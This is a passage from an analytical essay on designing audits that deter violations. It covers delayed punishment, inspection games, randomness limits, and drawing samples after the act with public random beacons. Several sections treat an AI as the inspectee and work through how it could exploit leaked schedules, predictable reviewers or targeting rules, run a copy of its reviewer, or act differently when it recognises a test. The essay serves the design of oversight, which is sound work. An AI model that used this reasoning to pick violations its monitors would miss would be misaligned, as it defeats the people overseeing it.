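In a third experiment, reported in *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues, 2021), participants guessed cards and could sometimes cheat by looking first. Cheaters faced a 25 percent chance of a fine and a one-round suspension. The researchers delayed the news of whether a cheater had been caught, the punishment, both, or neither. Each delay lasted two rounds. Deterrence was strongest when they delayed neither or both, and weakest when they delayed only one.

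In both tax experiments, the penalty came immediately after the late news. This is most similar to one of the weaker arrangements in the card game. A delay of two rounds in a game is different from a delay of three weeks, so the results may not contradict each other, but they give no general reason to make people wait.

### Swift punishment outside the laboratory

Criminologists have long assumed that swift punishment deters better. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) summarises the literature as ranking the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. If that is right, raising R to make up for a delay replaces a stronger influence with a weaker one.

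There is little evidence on the effect of speed, however. When Dušek and Traxler surveyed scholars of crime, 48 percent said that swiftness plays a major role in deterrence, but 35 percent knew of no evidence and another 22 percent called it scarce. *Classical deterrence theory revisited*, by Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, notes that empirical studies only occasionally include swiftness. An early exception, *Deterrence and the Celerity of the Death Penalty* (1980), compared American states and found no sign that quicker executions reduced homicide.

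The best-known practical trial of swift punishment was a Hawaiian probation programme called HOPE, which punished each detected lapse at once, usually with a few days in jail. Its first results were encouraging, but the programme changed the certainty and severity of punishment as well as its speed. Dušek and Traxler note that later trials of similar programmes failed to reproduce those results.

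Their own study of speed cameras isolates the effect of delay from other factors. They used the early backlog and also had the town's software randomly order 11,250 tickets, so that some went out within four days and others typically after two to four weeks. A ticket reduced a driver's likelihood of speeding by 34 to 44 percent, and the effect lasted. It was no weaker when the ticket came late, even by three months.

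A wait of four weeks or more did reduce the share of drivers who paid on time, by 7 to 9 percent. Dušek and Traxler think drivers took a late ticket as a sign that the town would also be slow to pursue unpaid fines. This gives auditors a reason to avoid at least visible delays, since a backlog that inspectees can see may lead them to expect weak enforcement in general.

The study covers what drivers did after receiving a ticket, so it does not show whether expecting a swift ticket would have prevented the first offence. But drivers slowed down only once the ticket arrived, so an earlier ticket meant fewer weeks of speeding, whether or not the prospect of a ticket deters anyone. In an audit, each week of delay likewise gives an undetected violator another week to continue the violation.

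### Waiting when the inspectee is an AI

The benefits that the tax experiments found depend on human reactions. A student who has cheated may spend three weeks worrying, but an AI agent may stop running when it finishes its task, so nothing like waiting happens before any punishment. If the agent compares expected gains and losses, it has no reason to overestimate a small risk just because it has read about the risk rather than experienced it. A model trained on human writing might still imitate human caution, but an auditor should not count on this without testing it.

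Discounting could differ just as much. An AI with long-term goals might discount less than any human, so a penalty ten years away would keep most of its deterrent effect as long as the AI could still be punished then. An AI that cares only about its present task would ignore a penalty that arrives an hour after the task ends, which makes s zero for all but the fastest audits. The 5 percent rate used above is a guess for people and firms.

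Even if an inspectee does not dread punishment, delaying feedback makes it harder for it to learn what the reviewer overlooks. An inspectee can gradually work this out if it learns after every action whether the reviewer objected, but it does so much more slowly if results arrive only once a quarter and without details. A public beacon weakens this protection because the inspectee can see which of its records the auditor drew. The auditor can reduce the problem by committing the records daily and drawing from the whole quarter at the end, but this leaves early violations undetected for up to three months.

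The auditor could also measure how an AI responds to delay. It could give a model the same tempting task many times, say in some runs that a penalty would follow within the task and in others that it would follow weeks later, and compare the violation rates. A model that recognised the test might behave differently in real use, so it would be safest to treat the result as an upper bound on s.

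## How much of a better predictor's advantage remains

A better predictor can learn more about the rules, the audit rate and the reviewer, because these already exist when an inspectee decides whether to break a rule. But it can learn nothing about the random value that will select the sample, because that value has not been generated yet.

### The same risk for every forecaster

Let K be everything that anyone could know at the time of the act, including the log so far, the auditor's habits, all past beacon values and the code of the selection program. Suppose the draw gives every record the same chance p and is independent of K. Independence means that knowing K, or any part of it, leaves the chance unchanged:

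P(the auditor draws this record | K) = p.

The inspectee makes its forecast from K, perhaps with some random numbers of its own, so the forecast contains no more information about the draw than K does. The risk of an audit is therefore p whatever the forecast is, and it is the same for a careless clerk as for a machine that can predict every word the auditor will speak. At p = 0.10, nobody can do better than to forecast "no audit" every time, which takes no skill and is right 90 percent of the time.

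Knowing the audit rate, the selection program and the exact second of the draw does not help the inspectee, because no opportunity to violate is safer than another. This is true even if it can choose freely among a thousand opportunities.

The result needs a uniform draw. If some records are less likely to be drawn than others and the inspectee can tell which ones from K, it can choose those. The auditor should also fix the rate p instead of the number of draws m, because with m fixed, p = m/N falls as the log grows, and the inspectee has some control over N. Independence depends on the physical and cryptographic assumptions behind the beacon.

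### What a leaked schedule costs

An audit whose sample is chosen beforehand loses this protection even if the inspectee learns only part of the schedule. Suppose the auditor has listed 100 of 1,000 actions for inspection, and the inspectee's forecast is right 80 percent of the time for both listed and unlisted actions.

| | On the list | Not on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast says "audit" | 80 | 180 | 260 |
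| Forecast says "no audit" | 20 | 720 | 740 |

An inspectee that violates only when no audit is forecast faces an audit risk of 20 in 740, or 2.7 percent. Deterring it requires a loss 36 times the gain (720/20), instead of 9 times.

This forecast is right less often than the empty forecast that always says "no audit", yet it quadruples the necessary penalty. It is useful because it sorts the actions into a safer group and a riskier one. For a forecast that is right with probability a in both directions, the condition becomes

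R/G ≥ (1 − p)/p × a/(1 − a).

| Accuracy of the forecast | Required R/G at p = 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 50% (a guess) | 9 |
| 60% | 13.5 |
| 80% | 36 |
| 90% | 81 |
| 99% | 891 |

If the penalty is 20 times the gain, an audit without leaks easily deters the inspectee. With the 80 percent forecast, the inspectee commits 740 violations, gains G from 720 of them and loses 20G on each of the other 20, for a profit of 320G. The auditor finds 20 violations in its 100 inspections, so it knows something is wrong. With a 99 percent forecast, the inspectee commits 892 violations and the auditor finds only one.

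An auditor can make up for a leak with more inspections, but would need many more of them. To bring the risk back to 10 percent for an inspectee with the 80 percent forecast, the auditor would have to inspect 31 percent of all actions, assuming the forecast stayed as accurate as before.

### Watching the inspections go by

An inspectee that can see inspections does not need a leak. Dresher's 1962 game, which von Stengel generalises, shows how much it can gain by watching. The auditor has m inspections to spread over N periods, and the inspectee wants to violate once. After each period, the inspectee knows whether the auditor came. The inspectee's payoff is 1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for compliance, and the auditor's payoffs are the negatives of these.

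Take two periods and one inspection. Let x be the probability that the auditor inspects in the first period.

- If the inspectee violates in the first period, it loses 1 with probability x and gains 1 otherwise, so it expects 1 − 2x.
- If it waits, it sees whether the auditor has used up the inspection. With probability x it has, and the inspectee can violate safely in the second period. Otherwise an inspection is certain to come, and the inspectee complies. It expects x.

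The auditor does best by making the two equal, at x = 1/3. The game is then worth 1/3 to the inspectee.

Now suppose the auditor draws one of the two records after the inspectee has acted in both periods. A violation in either period has an even chance of discovery, so its expected payoff is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Drawing the record afterwards removes the inspectee's entire advantage without adding an inspection.

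With more periods, von Stengel's formula gives the value of Dresher's game. If the gain is 1 and the penalty is R, the value to an inspectee with one intended violation is

C(N − 1, m) / [Rᵐ + C(N, 1)Rᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(N, m)].

For ten periods, three inspections and a penalty of 1, this comes to 84/(1 + 10 + 45 + 120) = 84/176, or 0.48. With a later draw, the inspectee escapes with probability 0.7 and expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. The improvement is smaller here because the penalty is too low for the audit rate. Whenever the sample is drawn, a penalty equal to the gain deters only with an audit probability p of at least one half.

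The timing matters more once the penalty is large enough.

| Penalty, if the gain is 1 | Value when the inspectee watches | Value with a later draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 2.33 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.006 | 0 |

With a later draw, the inspectee's expected profit reaches zero at a penalty of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. In Dresher's game it never quite reaches zero, because the inspectee loses nothing by waiting to see whether the auditor runs out of inspections early. The auditor therefore has to save inspections for the end. With one inspection in ten periods and a penalty of 1, it should inspect in each of the first nine periods with probability 1/11 and in the last with probability 2/11.

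A public commitment to the random schedule doesn't remove this advantage either. In von Stengel's version with commitment, the inspectee acts legally while inspections remain and starts violating once none are left. Its expected payoff is the same as before, although the auditor never catches a violation.

### A coin tossed in secret

The problem in Dresher's game comes from the fixed number of inspections. An auditor could instead toss a coin in every period, just as the inspectee acts. Past inspections would then not help the inspectee predict future ones, and there would be no list of planned inspections to steal. Von Stengel describes such a device, a "roulette wheel" that triggers an inspection with a known probability while the inspectee is choosing.

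If the coin is unpredictable, it meets the conditions of the independence result, so every forecaster faces the same risk p. A draw made after the act is no harder to predict than a good coin, so anyone who recommends it has to point to other advantages.

One difficulty is that the auditor has to toss the coin at the right time. If the auditor tosses it an hour early to give an inspector time to travel, the inspectee may learn the result during that hour from the travel arrangements. Many acts also take days, and an inspectee that sees an inspector arrive can stop halfway. With a later draw, the auditor prepares nothing until the inspectee has acted and committed, so the inspectee has nothing to overhear or observe beforehand.

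It is even harder for the auditor to prove that it tossed a secret coin honestly. Only the auditor sees the coin, so it can toss again until it gets the result it wants, or claim that the coin came up heads whenever it dislikes the inspectee. It could prove its honesty by committing to a year's tosses in January and revealing them in December, but then there is again a list that somebody can leak. A public random value drawn after the act avoids both problems, because outsiders can repeat the selection and the auditor never holds a secret about it.

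The proof also protects deterrence. Von Stengel notes that the version with commitment evidently requires commitment power, because an auditor that expects compliance would otherwise not inspect. An auditor that randomizes in secret can skip an inspection unnoticed, and an inspectee that understands the auditor's incentives may expect it to. When the sample is drawn after the act, everybody can see which records the auditor should have reviewed and can ask for the results.

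Drawing the sample after the act also lets the auditor select an exact number of records without making the selection predictable. If the auditor instead tosses a fair coin in each of two periods to decide whether to inspect, there will be one inspection on average, but a quarter of the time there will be two, so the auditor has to keep staff in reserve.

The coin has one advantage of its own, which is that an inspector who is present during the act can see things that no log records and may be able to stop an irreversible act. Where such acts matter most, an auditor might use both methods.

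### How much randomness an auditor needs

Tossing a coin in every period also uses up randomness. Game theorists have measured how much a player loses by running short of it, usually in a game called matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point if the coins match while the other wins a point if they differ. The game resembles an audit because one player is trying to be where the other is, and the other is trying to avoid it. The only safe way to play is at random, which takes one random bit per round.

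In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (2011), Budinich and Fortnow prove that a player with fewer than n(1 − γ) random bits for n rounds loses an average of at least γ points per round to an opponent with unlimited computing power. A player with just under 600 bits for 1,000 rounds therefore loses an average of at least 0.4 points per round.

The opponent first lists every sequence of choices that the player's bits could produce. After each round it crosses out the sequences that don't fit what it has seen, then bets on the most common next choice among those that remain. If nearly all of them have the same next choice, the opponent will probably win the round. If they are evenly split, it wins nothing on average, but it can cross out half the list and so learns one bit. Budinich and Fortnow show that the expected winnings and the bits learned add up to at least 1 per round.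 Since there are fewer than 600 bits to learn, at least 400 of the 1,000 points must be winnings.

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) shows that the need for fresh randomness extends to every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and to any game whose equilibria give each player only the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. The simple inspection game, in which the inspectee gains 2 or loses 1, is of the second kind, because at its equilibrium the inspectee gets 0 and the auditor gets −0.5, and neither can push the other any lower. The randomness the auditor needs therefore grows in proportion to the number of times the game is repeated.

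#### Biased coins and leaks

An auditor's random source may also be imperfect. In *How to play with a biased coin?*, Gossner and Vieille (2002) studied a player whose only randomness comes from watching a fixed sequence of random signals. How well the player can do depends on the signals' entropy, a measure of their randomness. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 11 percent of the time has about 0.5 bits.

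In matching pennies, a player who let this biased coin decide every round would lose 0.78 points a round, because the opponent would always bet on tails. The theorem implies that good play cuts the long-run loss to 0.5 points a round. The player saves up several tosses, turns them into fewer fair choices, and plays predictably in the remaining rounds. Neyman and Okada derived the same relation between entropy and payoff for a player whose strategy as a whole has limited entropy.

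In *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*, Valizadeh and Gohari (2017) also let the opponent see a signal correlated with the player's own. The player's long-run payoff then depends on the entropy that remains given the opponent's signal. If the opponent can guess a fair coin correctly 80 percent of the time, 0.72 bits remain. A player who ignored the leak would lose 0.6 points a round, while one who extracted the remaining randomness would lose only 0.28. They show that knowing exactly what the opponent had seen would not reduce this loss further. An auditor with a leaky source can therefore avoid part of the loss if it knows how much information leaks, even if it doesn't know which information.

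#### What this means for a later draw

In all these games the opponent sees each choice before making its next one. In an audit with a later draw, the inspectee commits to the whole log before it sees any part of the sample, so the auditor needs much less randomness. To audit a tenth of a log, the auditor could draw one random digit and review every record whose number ends in it. This takes 3.3 bits and gives each record exactly a 10 percent chance of being reviewed.

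The weakness is that records with the same last digit are either all sampled or all skipped. If ten violations in a log of 1,000 share a last digit, all ten escape with probability 0.90, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary random sample of 100. The auditor therefore needs enough randomness to draw records separately. NoCherry, the protocol that selects records with a drand value, expands 256 random bits into a sample. That is too few bits to produce all of the roughly 2⁴⁶⁴ possible samples of 100 from 1,000, but nobody can exploit the difference without breaking the keyed hash.

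Budinich and Fortnow show that in repeated games where both players have realistic limits on their computing power, a few random bits can replace many, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though most of modern cryptography assumes they do.

How well a better predictor would do therefore depends on what makes it better. An inspectee that understands people, institutions and software far better than the auditor still learns nothing about the draw. But one with unlimited computing power could compute every future drand value, because the public key already determines them all. Against such an inspectee, only fresh physical randomness, such as CURBy's, would keep the risk at p.

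### Ahmed's "Dicing with Death"

Philosophers have asked whether it is rational to pay for randomness when facing a better predictor. In Arif Ahmed's paper "Dicing with Death" (2014), Death has predicted whether you will be in Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow and is waiting for you there. He is nearly always right. A merchant offers, for a small fee, to choose your city by tossing a coin that Death cannot predict. You will almost certainly die if you choose for yourself, but the toss gives you an even chance of surviving.

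Ahmed thinks you should obviously buy the coin, and he uses the case as an objection to causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by what it causes. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out the calculation with survival worth 10. Death's appointment is already fixed. If you think Death is equally likely to be in either city, going straight to either is worth 5, while the coin is worth 5 minus the fee. If you think one city is safer, going there is worth more than 5. Either way, causal decision theory advises against buying the coin. Evidential decision theory, which also counts what your choice indicates about Death's prediction, advises buying it.

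A blog post, also called *Dicing with death*, defends the causal theory. Someone who is exactly undecided still ends up in one of the cities, so something must break the tie, and to that person it works like a coin toss. The merchant's coin is worth buying only if Death can predict how the indecision will end but not how the coin will land. The post concedes that the causal theory has trouble in that case. The theory may endorse no option, because each one looks worse than some other as soon as you settle on it.

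That combination is close to the position of an auditor whose decisions the inspectee can predict. Thinking harder about where to look does not help, because the inspectee can foresee the conclusion, but a random draw does. Lu objects that it is hard to see how a predictor could foresee everything a person does and yet be unable to predict a coin toss, and that the story is incomplete until someone explains this. In an audit, the explanation is that the inspectee predicts the auditor from the auditor's habits and incentives, which have no influence on the beacon.

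The dispute between the two theories also matters less in an audit. Death has made his prediction before you meet the merchant, but an auditor announces before the inspectee acts that it will draw a random sample afterwards. The announcement influences the act, so both theories can recommend making it.

A similar difficulty arises after the inspectee has acted. Reviewing the sample takes a lot of work and cannot change what the inspectee has already done. An auditor that considered only this one log might skip the review, and an inspectee that foresaw this would not be deterred. An auditor that expects to conduct further audits has more reason to do the review, because it affects how the inspectee behaves later. If there will be only one audit, someone has to bind the auditor in advance to carry out the review.

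### What the inspectee can still predict

#### The reviewer's verdict

Von Stengel's model assumes that an inspection always catches a violation in progress. In an audit of records, the reviewer recognises a violation only with probability d. This probability depends on the record and the reviewer, which both exist or are taking shape when the inspectee acts, so the independence result does not cover the reviewer's verdict.

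Suppose the auditor draws 10 percent of the records and the penalty is 20 times the gain. Deterrence then requires pd to be at least 1/21, or about 0.048. An act that the reviewer recognises with probability d = 0.9 carries a 0.09 risk of detection, and one with d = 0.3 carries a risk of 0.03.

| d | Risk of being caught | Expected result of a violation | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% | 0.91G − 1.80G = −0.89G | Yes |
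| 0.3 | 3% | 0.97G − 0.60G = +0.37G | No |

If the two kinds of violation are equally common, d averages 0.6 and the average risk is 6 percent. The penalty is then sufficient for an inspectee that cannot tell the two kinds apart, because it would lose 0.26G per violation on average. An inspectee that can tell them apart commits only the second kind, so an auditor who knew only the average would wrongly think the penalty sufficient for it too.

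The forecast need not be perfect. Suppose the reviewer recognises 60 percent of violations, and the inspectee can predict the verdict correctly 80 percent of the time, both for violations that the reviewer would recognise and for those it would miss. When the inspectee expects the reviewer to miss a violation, the reviewer still recognises it with probability

0.12/(0.12 + 0.32) = 0.27.

At p = 0.10, the risk is 2.7 percent, and deterrence requires a penalty of about 36 times the gain. These figures are almost the same as for an inspectee that could predict a leaked inspection schedule with the same accuracy.

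The auditor can also draw the reviewers later. Suppose one reviewer recognises the first kind of violation with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3, and another has these probabilities reversed. If the auditor always uses the same reviewer, the inspectee chooses the kind of violation that this reviewer tends to miss. If a random value assigns one of the two reviewers to each record after the inspectee has committed, both kinds have d = 0.6 and the auditor deters both without more reviews.

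This helps only where the reviewers' weaknesses differ, so a draw between two copies of one AI model would add little.

#### The targeting rule

If a sampling rule favours suspicious records, an inspectee that knows the rule can limit itself to violations that look ordinary. The audit's effectiveness then depends on the lowest sampling probability the rule gives to any record in which a violation would be worthwhile.

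If the penalty is 20 times the gain and the reviewer is perfect, the chance of drawing a violation has to be at least 4.8 percent to deter it. In the earlier example, the mixed draw that Baser and colleagues use guarantees a model's least favoured layers only a 2 percent chance of being drawn, so it would not deter a violation in those layers.

Under their security guarantee, a server has a negligible chance of cheating on a commitment, but the chance that a wrong output goes unnoticed depends on how the client distributes its checks.

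#### Gaps and the will to punish

An act that leaves no record cannot be selected for audit, so an inspectee that can predict which of its acts the log will miss knows the draw will not select them.

The inspectee may also foresee that a violation will go unpunished even if the auditor recognises it. Let w be the probability that a recognised violation leads to the penalty. The condition becomes pdw ≥ G/(G + R). In the example, the violation with d = 0.9 is deterred only if w is at least 0.53. If the inspectee expects the auditor to punish half of the violations it recognises, the risk of the penalty is 4.5 percent, slightly below the 4.8 percent required.

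An inspectee can often judge w better than it can judge d. An auditor may depend on the inspectee's services, fear a lawsuit, or want to avoid admitting that its own supervision failed. People outside the audit can usually see such pressures too. A penalty that follows automatically from the published result, such as the loss of a deposit, leaves the inspectee less to predict.

### Whether the scheme solves the problem or moves it

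Drawing the sample after the act arguably solves the prediction problem, because it gives every inspectee the same chance of selection, which secrecy cannot guarantee. But it may only move the problem to the reviewer, since an inspectee can still predict what the auditor will see, even if it can no longer predict when the auditor will look.

An example shows how far each view is correct. The inspectee has 1,000 opportunities to violate, half with d = 0.9 and half with d = 0.3. The audit rate is 10 percent, the penalty is 20 times the gain, and every violation counts separately.

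| What the inspectee can predict | Its total profit |
|---|---|
| The full inspection list | 900G |
| The list with 80 percent accuracy | 488G |
| Only which violations the reviewer tends to miss | 185G |
| Neither the sample nor the reviewer | 0 |

When an auditor replaces a fully predictable schedule with a sample drawn after the act, the inspectee moves from the first row to the third and loses about four-fifths of its profit. If the inspectee could predict the old schedule with 80 percent accuracy, it loses 62 percent. An auditor that had kept a random schedule perfectly secret deters no more than before, because its inspectee was already in the third row, but it can now prove that it did not choose the sample.

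Drawing the sample later also changes which violations remain open to the inspectee. If it has the inspection list beforehand, it can commit any violation, however blatant, at a time that won't be inspected. Under a later draw, it is limited to violations that the reviewer tends to miss. In the example these are as valuable as the others, but in practice an inspectee may have to settle for smaller or more laborious ones. The scheme is more useful if the most damaging violations are also the easiest to recognise.

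This favours the first view for violations that recomputation can expose, because d is then close to 1 and the sample is almost the only thing left for the inspectee to predict. The second view is closer to the truth when the verdict depends on judgement, especially if the inspectee is a very capable AI. Such an AI may understand the reviewer better than the auditor does, and may even be able to run a copy of the reviewer.

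Moving the problem to the reviewer still makes it easier to work on. An auditor can't tell from clean results whether somebody has leaked its inspection list, but it can test a reviewer with planted violations, replace it, choose one at random, or have a better one recheck old records. None of this helps with a violation that every available reviewer nearly always misses. With a penalty of 20 times the gain, even reviewing every record in the log would not deter such a violation if d is below 0.048.
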